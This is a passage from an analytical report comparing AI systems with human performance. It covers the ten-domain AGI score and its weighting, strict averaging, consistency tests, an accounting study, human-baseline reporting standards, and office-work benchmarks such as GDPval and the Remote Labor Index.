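The adult is also idealised. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, 100% represents someone highly proficient at everything on the list, which is a higher standard than having a college degree. The sample questions cover topics such as the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the main goals of the Congress of Vienna, and many graduates would struggle with one or the other. An AI could therefore outscore many educated people and still score well below 100%.

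### Regrouping the domains

A list of domains is a set of weights, so the total depends on where one domain ends and the next begins. The table below shows the total for three other lists, with the domains on each list again counting equally.

| List of domains | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 27% | 57% |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged | 28% | 61% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics merged | 19% | 47% |
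| Speed left out | 27% | 60% |

There is a case for each of these. Storing and retrieving a memory are both parts of remembering. AI systems gain most from their vast training data in knowledge, literacy and mathematics, so a high score in all three may reflect one advantage counted three times. Speed depends partly on hardware, which is why Burnell and colleagues keep it separate. The first merger halves the weight of GPT-5's zero on storage, and the second cuts the weight of its three best results. Depending on the list of domains, GPT-5's total is either well above half or below half.

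Two of the paper's findings hold however the domains are grouped. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain and higher in seven, so no weights can reverse their order. Its lead is also fairly steady, at 28 to 33 points across the four lists. Whether a system counts as AGI doesn't depend on the weights either, because reaching 100% takes full marks in every domain. The claim that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI does depend on the weights.

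A different definition can still change the verdict. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definitions it considered, only those based on task performance supported the claim. The claim did not hold under the ten-domain test or under definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under definitions based on economic value, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so others need to repeat the exercise. The paper does show that the claim sounds stronger than it is because "a well-educated adult" suggests a demanding test of the whole range of abilities, while "many cognitive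 tasks" lets the speaker pick the tasks.

### What the theory of human abilities supports

The ten domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of studies. In these studies, researchers give many different tests to many people and look for tests on which the same people do well. Someone good at one vocabulary test is usually good at another. Researchers then use a statistical method called factor analysis to group the tests by these patterns. In the theory, dozens of narrow abilities form a smaller number of broad ones, with a general factor at the top. Since the late 1990s, nearly all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have moved towards this scheme.

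This gives Hendrycks and colleagues a reason for their boundaries that has nothing to do with AI. Otherwise, a tester who wanted a model to score well could create separate domains for algebra, geometry and calculus. It also means the list includes abilities that AI companies might leave out because their systems lack them, such as remembering last week's conversation.

But the theory describes how people differ, and AI systems need not differ in the same way. People who score well on one broad ability tend to score well on the others, a pattern called the positive manifold, so the choice of weights matters less for them. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, a profile that would be very odd in a person. The theory also doesn't supply weights. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each domain 10% to reward breadth, and write that other weightings could be reasonable.

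Some of the test items are also specific to AI. Avoiding hallucinations, or made-up facts, accounts for 4 of the 10 points for memory retrieval, and both models got zero. Three of the points for visual processing are for generating images and short videos, such as a video of somebody typing, and GPT-5 earned 2 of them. Most well-educated adults would earn few of these points without a camera or software, so on this item the AI has to do more than the person it is supposed to match.

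The boundaries between domains also mean that one weakness can lower several scores. Several of the speed tests involve images or sounds, which GPT-5 processes slowly, so its trouble with these lowers its speed score as well as its scores for seeing and hearing. The boundaries also affect where an improvement counts. GPT-5 can handle much longer texts than GPT-4, but both models already had full marks for working memory on text, so the gain appeared under reading instead.

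An AI system that can't store new memories may still manage by rereading a long record of earlier work, and one that misremembers facts can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for the missing ability. They argue that rereading everything is slow and expensive, and that it stops working when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. That is a good reason to score memory separately, but a weaker reason to think that a system with a low total can't do a given job, because employers care whether the work gets done, and people also rely on notes.

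### Stricter averages

Adding up the points lets a system make up for a zero in one domain with full marks in another. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system with 90 points whose only weakness is a zero on memory storage, and which would in effect have amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) keeps a single number but calculates it with averages that penalise low scores more heavily.

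The calculation uses the generalised mean, which raises each score to a chosen power *p*, takes the ordinary average of the results, then raises that average to the power 1/*p*. With *p* = 1, this is just the ordinary average of the scores. With *p* = −1, a score of 10 becomes 1/10 and a score of 90 becomes 1/90, so the low score contributes nine times as much to the average of the results. At *p* = 0, 1/*p* would mean dividing by zero, so mathematicians use the value that the formula approaches as *p* nears 0, which is the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores).

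For a system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another, the results are:

| *p* | Name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 |
| 0.5 | | 40 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 30 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18 |
| Towards −∞ | Lowest score | 10 |

A system that scores 50 in both domains gets a total of 50 whatever the value of *p*. The more uneven a system's scores are, the further its total falls as *p* decreases.

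Fourati applied this to the ten domains and then averaged the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

| *p* | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the range | 7% | 24% |

The starting figure for GPT-5 is 58% instead of 57%, apparently because Fourati gives it 5 points for working memory rather than the 4 in the table above. This difference is small compared with the drop to 24%.

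Most of that drop comes from GPT-5's single zero. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth of full marks. The result depends heavily on this floor. Raising it to 1% increases GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to 39%, and its overall score from 24% to about 36%. With a floor a thousand times smaller than Fourati's, the geometric mean falls to 8%. Nobody can measure whether a model's long-term memory is worth a hundredth of a person's or a millionth, so these figures depend more on the choice of floor than on GPT-5's abilities.

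Regrouping affects the geometric mean even more than the ordinary average. Merging memory storage with retrieval gives a combined score of 20% and removes the zero. The ordinary average then rises by about 4 points, while the geometric mean rises from 16% to 55%. A tester who wants a strict average therefore has to defend the list of domains more carefully, since moving one boundary can change whether any domain scores zero.

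Within each domain, Hendrycks and colleagues add the points for each part. When Fourati used weighted geometric means there as well, GPT-5's auditory processing score fell from 60% to 1.4%, because it had no points for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. Its reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%. Fourati concludes that even 24% is an upper bound. But the same reasoning could be extended to single questions, and then nearly anyone who got one wrong would score close to zero.

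A strict average can also hide real progress. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the mathematics score rose from 4 to 10 and the reasoning score from 0 to 7, yet the harmonic mean stayed at zero. A future model with full marks in nine domains that still couldn't store memories would have a geometric mean of 25%. If GPT-5 improved only its memory storage, from 0 to 30%, its geometric mean would be 55%. Few people would consider the improved GPT-5 more than twice as capable as the nearly perfect model. Fourati accepts that the harmonic mean is too punitive, which is why the proposed score averages over a range of settings. But GPT-5 scores close to zero in half of that range, so the choice to stop at −1 also lowers the score.

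Fourati's main argument for a strict average is that abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in one limits the whole. Henry Molaison, an American patient with amnesia, could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953. He later scored above average on an intelligence test but could not live independently. An ordinary average reflects how much he could still do, while a strict one reflects how much losing one ability limited him. Which is more useful depends on the task. GPT-5 can solve a calculus problem without storing anything for the next day, but it would be a poor replacement for a colleague who is expected to learn the job.

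The proposal's other support is that its results resemble scores on difficult reasoning tests. Under the proposal, GPT-5 gets 24%, and versions of it scored about 10% and 18% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. GPT-4 gets 7%, and it scored about 6% on another test, BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence because test percentages depend on how hard the designers made the questions, and a different floor or range for *p* would have produced a different match.

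### Getting easy questions right every time

The same choice between averages arises when a system attempts one task several times. A tester can count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, report the share of attempts that succeed, or require every attempt to succeed. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, these rules give the highest score, the ordinary average and the lowest score, respectively.

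*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), scored 18 models in three ways on questions that most people find easy. One question shows a neon sign, and the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They reached 100% when success on any of several tries was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%.

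*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses similar measures for rewordings of a question. Best-case accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording, and strict accuracy is the share it gets right in every wording. The gap between them is the share it gets right in some wordings but not all. On those questions, the model has the ability but doesn't use it reliably, whereas a model that fails every wording of a question probably lacks the ability.

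The strict average hid the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 across the ten domains, but on Humanity's First Exam the strictest measure shows differences that the most lenient one hides. Among the 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that Kelly and colleagues chose to illustrate the results, scores range from 98.5% to 100% on the most lenient measure and from 18.6% to 92.4% on the strictest. A lenient measure stops distinguishing between systems when nearly all of them succeed at least once, and a strict one does so when nearly all of them fail somewhere. An evaluator who reports only one of the two may miss most of the difference between systems.

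Small error rates matter more when a job has many steps. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most of its multi-step tasks. At 97% accuracy per step, a model would fail more than half of tasks with 23 or more steps, if errors are independent and uncorrected. Real systems can often check their work and try again, so the calculation is too pessimistic for jobs where mistakes are easy to notice.

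None of this shows that people are more reliable. The exam uses questions that a majority of people can answer, which is a much lower standard than answering every variant correctly every time. A person who gets 97% of such questions right, and whose mistakes are independent, would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. People also get bored and misread things. A fair comparison would test people with the same repetitions and score them by the same rule.

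The choice of questions also works against the AI. Kelly and colleagues started from popular social media posts about silly mistakes by AI systems, then wrote new questions and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Each failure also had to look absurd to a human reader. This makes sense for finding weaknesses, and the high single-try scores show that the best models have since overcome most of them. But the result is a sample of what AI finds unusually hard, like a vision test made of optical illusions, so it doesn't measure how often a model fails at easy questions in general.

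Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the models' remaining errors to mistakes in visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helps much less with these than with text. Rojas reports that 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include an image. A question with an image was therefore about twice as likely to produce a wrong answer as one without. The gap between people and AI would have been smaller on an exam with fewer images and larger on one made entirely of images.

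Another test from November 2026 makes AI look much worse at vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also consists of visual tasks that people find easy, and it counts a task as solved if a model succeeds in any of three tries. Even so, the best of the eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved only 65.6% of the tasks. Its highest score was 83.4%, on telling apart things that look nearly the same, and its lowest was 31.7%, on grounding, which broadly means locating the part of an image that a question refers to. The other seven models also did worst on grounding. In the ten-domain test, all of these tasks would fall under visual processing, which counts for 10% of the total, so a grader's choice of visual tasks could greatly change a model's score for that domain.

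## Accountants against models: which people, under which conditions

The ten-domain test compares AI with an idealised adult whose performance nobody has measured. When testers measure real people, the result depends on whom they recruit, what they let participants use and how they score the work. In an October 2026 accounting study, AI won by a wide margin, but the size of that margin depended heavily on the test conditions.

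### Twelve accountants and four tasks

Mercor hires professionals to write tasks and sells the resulting data to AI developers. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a study in which Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience. They worked on four month-end closes, the routine in which accountants settle a company's books for the month. For each close, they had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

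The accountants worked without AI and scored about 37% on average, with scores ranging from 0% to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. No accountant got a whole task right, so the gap would have been wider without partial credit.

Mercor had designed the study to measure how much AI improves accountants' work. The models scored perfectly on their own, leaving no improvement to measure, so Barton compared AI with unaided people instead. In *AppSci-Bench*, by contrast, the people had an AI assistant. Many employers will want to compare AI working alone with an accountant who uses AI, but the accounting tasks are too easy for the models to show a difference.

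Twelve people are few, but enough for the main comparison. If their individual averages had a standard deviation of 20 points, for example, the 95% confidence interval around 37% would run from about 24% to 50%, still far below 100%. Claude may sometimes fail despite its twenty perfect attempts, since a model with an 86% success rate would succeed 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. A more serious limit is that four tasks are a small sample of what accountants do at the end of a month.

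The result also depends on which AI model is tested. On the same tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored near 0%. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%. Some cheaper models, and some that anyone can download, still score below the accountants.

Barton also compares the cost of each correct item on the marking scheme, which was $0.21 for Claude and $10.35 for the accountants, or 49 times as much, with their time valued at the median US accountant's wage. Part of this difference comes from the accountants' lower accuracy. If they had got everything right in the same time, each item would have cost about $3.80, or 18 times Claude's cost.

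These figures don't include anyone checking Claude's work. A check that took a tenth as long as doing the task by hand would add about $0.38 per item and nearly triple the cost of using Claude. The accountants would still cost about 17 times as much. But people who score 37% on the task themselves may not be reliable checkers.

### Why people found the tasks hard

The four tasks are simplified versions of tasks from a benchmark that Mercor built with Ramp, a finance software company. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes how 42 accounting experts created the original 160 tasks. They planned ten fictional companies, planted contradictions in the companies' files, and kept a list of these traps. A typical task requires seven or eight files, and the instructions usually don't name them.

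The task writers originally set out to defeat AI models. According to Barton, this led them to include requirements that were realistic but hard to spot. The requirements also built on one another, so overlooking a single number could lead to a very low score.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a person and an AI separately fill in the same table of ten figures, calculating each figure from the one before, so one mistake makes every later figure wrong. The person has an 81% chance of getting each step right, and the AI has a 99% chance.

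| | Correct steps | Average score if the figures are separate | Average score if each depends on the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 81% | 81% | 37% |
| AI | 99% | 99% | 95% |

Because some figures depend on others, an 18-point gap grows to 57 points. Scoring this way may be fair, since a wrong figure in real accounts also makes the totals that depend on it wrong. But the accountants' score of 37% doesn't mean they did only about a third of the work correctly.

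The task writers predicted that a junior accountant would score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. Barton calls the participants juniors, in which case they did slightly better than predicted. But five and a half years of experience is a lot for a junior, and if they count as mid-level, they did much worse than predicted. Their classification doesn't affect whether AI is ahead now, since Claude scored 100%. It also barely changes when AI overtook them, since GPT-5, a 2025 model, had already passed even the mid-level prediction.

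The participants also had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company from earlier months. Claude had neither, but the people probably lost more, because accountants normally rely on both at work. In many firms, a more senior accountant would also review a junior's work and might catch the overlooked number. One of the task writers said that the traps were realistic, but that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

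Choosing tasks that AI fails usually makes AI look worse, as it did in Humanity's First Exam. But the questions in that exam also had to be easy for people, while the accounting tasks only had to be solvable by experts. Barton explains that some benchmark tasks, including the accounting ones, now take a group of experts tens of hours to build, and that one person couldn't complete them without similar time and help. The natural human baseline for such tasks might be a team.

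Barton thinks it makes sense for benchmarks to move in this direction, because some of AI's most valuable work may be what people can't do, or can't do affordably. Cars are useful because they go 60 miles an hour, which nobody expects a person to do. This is a good reason to build such tests, but also a reason not to treat people's scores on them as a measure of how well they do their jobs.

### How much of the job the tasks cover

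The date on which AI overtook accountants depends on the unit of comparison. In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four sets of professional accounting exams when given ten worked examples, as Benchek and colleagues recount. Yet GPT-4o, released a year later, scored near 0% on Mercor's simplified tasks. Someone who judged by exams could have said that AI had reached the level of a qualified accountant about two years before it outperformed the average participant in this study.

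The original, longer tasks are harder still. In July 2026, Benchek and colleagues tested nine models on them, and the best, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the marking criteria. The most consistent model got only 2.6% of the tasks entirely right on all eight tries. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 58% of the tasks, no model succeeded on any try. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* gives a top score of 71.5% on a later version of the benchmark, with 100 tasks, but the company still concludes that AI agents can't reliably close the books.

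These results show that a perfect score on four simplified tasks doesn't carry over to the work the tasks came from. They don't show that people do better than models on the full tasks, because the 12 accountants did only the simplified ones. A human baseline on the full tasks might well be lower than 37%.

The cost advantage doesn't automatically carry over to the full tasks either. Kern and colleagues gave models different budgets for these tasks, and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8% with $1 and 55.2% with $50. With the larger budget, it spent about $32 per attempt, or roughly $4 for each criterion it met, which is about 20 times what Claude Opus 5 cost on the simplified tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored within 4 points of Fable 5 while spending only about $5 per attempt, so the cost also depends greatly on the model.

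Auditing, in which accountants check a company's books, shows a similar gap between partial and complete success. For *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), researchers ran eleven models eight times on each of 45 audit tasks. Every model scored above 85% with partial credit, but the best, Claude Opus 5.5, met all the criteria in only 69% of its attempts. The researchers advise against using such systems without professional oversight.

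Barton concludes that the study covers only some of the skills in an accountant's job. The tasks tested attention to detail, searching through files and following instructions closely, which are what models do best. They didn't test talking to clients, asking the right questions or gradually learning how a company works. Kern and colleagues acknowledge that the full benchmark is also narrow. It leaves out tax, audit and the combined accounts of company groups, and doesn't test how a model behaves when it needs clarification.

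Barton's conclusion fits the evidence better than the claim in the article's title that AI outperforms "junior accountants". But the tested skills are a substantial part of accounting. Benchek and colleagues write that bookkeeping and the month-end close make up most of a bookkeeper's or staff accountant's job. AI could therefore save a firm's junior accountants much of their time without being able to replace any of them completely. Barton expects substantial productivity gains in accounting even if models stop improving, which is plausible for work as well defined as the four tasks.

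The same pattern appears outside accounting. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of comparisons with human experts, finds that AI has passed expert baselines on many tasks with clear limits and instructions, but that people remain measurably better at working reliably over long tasks, producing something truly new and learning efficiently. Other tests of office work, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, use whole deliverables or projects.

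Mercor's business gives it an interest in both results. Models that fail difficult accounting tasks need more training data, and models that beat accountants make the data look like a good investment. This is a reason for someone independent to repeat the study, although Barton is open about the features that worked against the accountants. Barton also says that Mercor considered not publishing because it feared people would misinterpret the results.

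### What to report about the people

In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines used in AI testing. According to Romero and colleagues' summary, many baselines came from small samples or from people who were easy to recruit. People and models didn't always answer the same questions, and reports often left out how uncertain the human scores were.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* builds on the same review. Following Wei and colleagues, it recommends choosing the sample size with a power calculation, which estimates how many participants a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Testers should also check whether their recruitment favours some kinds of people, since experts from one laboratory, for example, may share the same gaps in knowledge. They should also explain what they mean by "expert", which can refer to almost any level of training.

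Good conditions matter as much as good recruitment. AI developers often spend weeks finding the instructions and tools that get the best performance from a model, and a fair test requires a similar effort with people. They need enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard, such as a bonus for high scores. Otherwise the human baseline will be too low and the AI will look more capable than it is, which in a safety test means more dangerous. The time and tools should also resemble those in the situation the test is meant to represent.

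Under STREAM, a developer earns partial credit for the basic facts and full credit for a more complete account:

| Subject | Basic facts | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the tester recruited them |
| Results | Suitable summary of their scores | Uncertainty, and why the tester chose that summary |
| Conditions | Time allowed and tools available | Incentives, and time people actually spent |

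The standard includes an invented example in which 15 experts have eight hours and internet access but no AI. They earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score. They average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 65% would be above the average, but the tester couldn't be confident that it was better than experts in general.

The standard is meant for chemistry and biology studies, but its questions are also useful for Mercor's study. Barton's summary gives the number of accountants, their licences and experience, their average score and the time they took. It doesn't give their pay or the time limit, which could help explain the 37%. An accountant on a flat fee would have little financial reason to spend another hour looking for a hidden contradiction.

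Developers who don't test people have to explain why and offer another way to interpret the AI's score. They might ask a panel of experts in advance which scores would be worrying. They could also compare the model with a stronger one, but if each new model has to be only slightly better than the last, testers may never notice that the whole series has become dangerous.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows how a human baseline can change a reader's impression of a model. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other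 three.

One of those comparisons was uneven because the experts taking a virology test had to select every correct answer to each question, while Gemini had to pick only one. Two OpenAI models, o1 and o3, had the same score, 59%, when they had to pick one answer. When they had to find all the correct answers, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Comparing o3's score on the easier version with experts' scores on the harder one would have inflated o3's result by 15 percentage points.

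These details are easier to get right before a test than to fix afterwards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more recent proposal for reporting AI tests, includes a trial run and calibration of the baselines before the main test.

### Measuring against the whole world

Better reporting tells readers which people took part, but scores from different groups remain hard to compare. Being better than 12 accountants and being better than 15 virologists are different achievements. Romero and colleagues address this with their world-population scale, on which the difficulty of a question is

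*L* = −log*_B*(*p*)

where *p* is the share of people in the world who would answer correctly and *B* is the base, which sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. Suppose 80 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people could answer a question. Then *p* is 1%, and with a base of 10 the question is at level 2. If only 8 million could answer it, it would be at level 3. The paper also uses an older version of the formula that adds half a level, so the same two questions would be at 2.5 and 3.5.

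A figure in one of Mercor's tables might be at level 3 on the world scale, meaning very few people could work it out, even if most accountants could. An AI that got it right would not be doing anything unusual for an accountant. The world scale is useful for judging how rare an ability is, but a firm deciding who should do its books also needs to know how accountants perform.

The scale is meant to make levels comparable between different abilities, which requires the right base for each. Romero and colleagues started with difficulty ratings assigned by a language model, then estimated how quickly human success falls as the ratings rise. For knowledge, they found a base of about 5, so about 1 in 25 people could answer a question two levels up. For volume, roughly the amount of material a task involves, the base was about 32, so only about 1 in 1,000 could. For comprehension, the base was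 close to 1, so people did about as well on questions with high ratings as on those with low ones. For social understanding, success rose with the rating, probably because there were too few difficult questions for a good estimate.

The values of *p* are also uncertain because a language model estimated them. Romero and colleagues give the model the question, a description of the schoolchildren or adults who took the test, and their success rate. They ask it to allow for differences in age, schooling, language and health, and for how much people forget after leaving school.

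To test the method, Romero and colleagues gave language models the results of one group, such as younger participants, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. The predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, a set of reasoning questions, and by 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for schoolchildren. On TIMSS, the groups' unadjusted success rates were a better guide to which questions people found hard than the models' predictions were. The unadjusted rates had a correlation of about 0.83 with the true results, compared with about 0.5 to 0.7 for the predictions.

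Predicting the world's results from those of test takers is a bigger step, and nobody has the data to check it. The risk is greatest for rare abilities, where small errors change the level a lot. If the true share is 50%, an estimate 3 percentage points too high hardly changes the level. If the true share is 0.1%, the same error moves the question from level 3 to about level 1.5. Claims that AI has surpassed the best people depend on such questions, which need the most accurate estimates.

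## Office work: single deliverables, whole projects and occupations

Most office work comes in larger units than the short tasks Mercor gave its accountants, and the size of the unit greatly affects how AI compares with people. In tests from autumn 2025, GPT-5 beat experienced professionals 39% of the time at single pieces of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet. It completed only 1.7% of whole freelance projects to an acceptable standard.

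### Single deliverables

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) present OpenAI's test of single deliverables, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and, from each, chose the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. For each task, they supplied a request, usually with reference files, and a finished deliverable.

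For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the professional's deliverable with those of AI models, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. The paper also describes this as "just over half", which doesn't match its figure. The blinding was imperfect, since Grok, a model from xAI, sometimes mentioned its own name.

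Work that loses in this test can still be usable. When other experts re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% as bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use. In 23% of ratings, they preferred GPT-5's version. In the rest, nearly half, they judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If the pass mark had been "fit for use", GPT-5 would therefore have passed on about 82% of the tasks instead of 39%.

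The test also gives the model more help than a new colleague would get. The requests specify where to find the data and how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* later ranked AI models against one another on the 220 public tasks. It gives each model an Elo rating, a score used to predict which of two models will win a head-to-head comparison. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on a newer version of the test. On the usual Elo scale, Sol would win about 56% of comparisons between the two. Astra also took fewer turns per task, 24 against Sol's 45. A gap between two models doesn't show whether either is better than a professional, so these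 ratings can't update the 47.6%.

### Counting review and rework

GPT-5 finished the average GDPval task 90 times faster than a professional and 474 times more cheaply. But these figures assume that someone uses the result without checking it. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the time needed if a professional reviews the model's work and does the task from scratch whenever that work isn't good enough:

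*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the time the model takes, *R* the time for the review, and *H* the time a professional needs to do the task. The model's win rate is used as *w*, the chance that its work is good enough.

On average, a professional needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review GPT-5's output. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and had a win rate of 39%. If a professional reviews every output and redoes the other 61% of tasks, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. This makes the work 1.12 times faster than a professional working alone, compared with 90 times faster if review and rework are left out. The same calculation for cost gives $307 per task instead of $361, a saving of 15%.

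| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without review | Speed-up with review and rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

When review time is included, the slowest model saves the most time because its work has to be redone least often. Using GPT-4o would have made the professional slower. By the formula, a model saves time only when *w* × *H* is greater than *M* + *R*, which at GPT-5's speed means winning more than 28% of the time. Because of review, the professional would finish only about 3.6 times faster even if every deliverable were good enough.

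Several of the assumptions lower the estimated speed-up from using the model. Professionals would often correct a flawed draft instead of starting again, and the formula leaves out the review that their own work needs. If the reviewer passed everything fit for use, *w* would be about 0.82 and the speed-up about 2.2.

The formula also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, which favours the model. By the experts' ratings, nearly 2% of GPT-5's deliverables would have been catastrophic. If reviewers missed one in ten of those, an average loss of about $30,000 per missed mistake would cancel the $54 saved per task. People make catastrophic mistakes too, but the study gives no rate for them.

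### Whole projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, product design, video, games and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the index, buying most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. On average, the projects had taken freelancers 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took less than 11.5 hours and half cost under $200.

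An agent receives the client's brief and any input files. Three people compare its result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. To pass, it must satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's did. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional.

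The best agent at launch, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Some failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes. Agents did best at audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

Weighting projects by price makes the result look even worse for AI. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2%. The weighting also changes the order of the other agents. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5, but GPT-5's were worth more, at $1,180 against $858.

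The rates have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the mid-2026 results. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported them in July with a slightly higher top score of 16.1%. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) gives the November results.

| Results from | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
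| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models account for only part of the increase. By mid-2026, the testers were giving agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised their work. They also allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, not far below the median freelancer's price of $200. These conditions are reasonable for testing what AI can do, but they make the 2025 and 2026 scores harder to compare.

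The index uses the freelancer's deliverable as the standard, so the human score is 100% by construction and doesn't measure how often people succeed. Freelancers supplied samples of their past work, and the researchers discarded many of the projects they collected. A second freelancer given the same brief might well fail to match the chosen sample on some projects. Fable 5.2's 41.3% is therefore further below this standard than it would be below a typical freelancer's score.

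### A test of tax work

Surge AI, which like Mercor sells data and expert work to AI developers, also tests models on whole assignments. Its *DAYJOB* (2026) includes 50 tax assignments, such as preparing a return, reviewing an earlier filing or advising a client. A typical assignment comes with about 30 files, which may contradict one another. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time.

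Some marks are for noticing what the client didn't ask about. In one assignment, a woman who has moved out of her flat wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Both dates qualify for a large tax exemption, but she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027. GPT-6 Astra never mentioned that deadline in five attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in all five. A question limited to the two proposed dates would have missed this difference.

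An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the marking criteria. Suppose an assignment has 40 criteria, and an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It needs to meet 38 and would pass only 22% of the time. A pass rate of 10.8% is therefore compatible with getting most of the work right. The pass rate also doesn't show that tax professionals would do better. In Mercor's study, none of the accountants got a whole task right.

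### How both kinds of result can be right

Success on a whole project can be much less likely than success on any one part. When every step has to go right, as in the job that needed all four skills, the steps' chances of success are multiplied together. A project with ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, has about a 60% chance of succeeding overall (0.95¹⁰).

Measuring whole projects can also make steady progress look sudden. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to study AI on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found that AI had mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of abrupt jumps on a few. But if the success rate for each step rises gradually from 80% to 95%, the success rate for a project that requires ten independent steps rises from 11%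 to 60%. Scores on the Remote Labor Index could therefore rise sharply while AI improves at single tasks at an ordinary pace.

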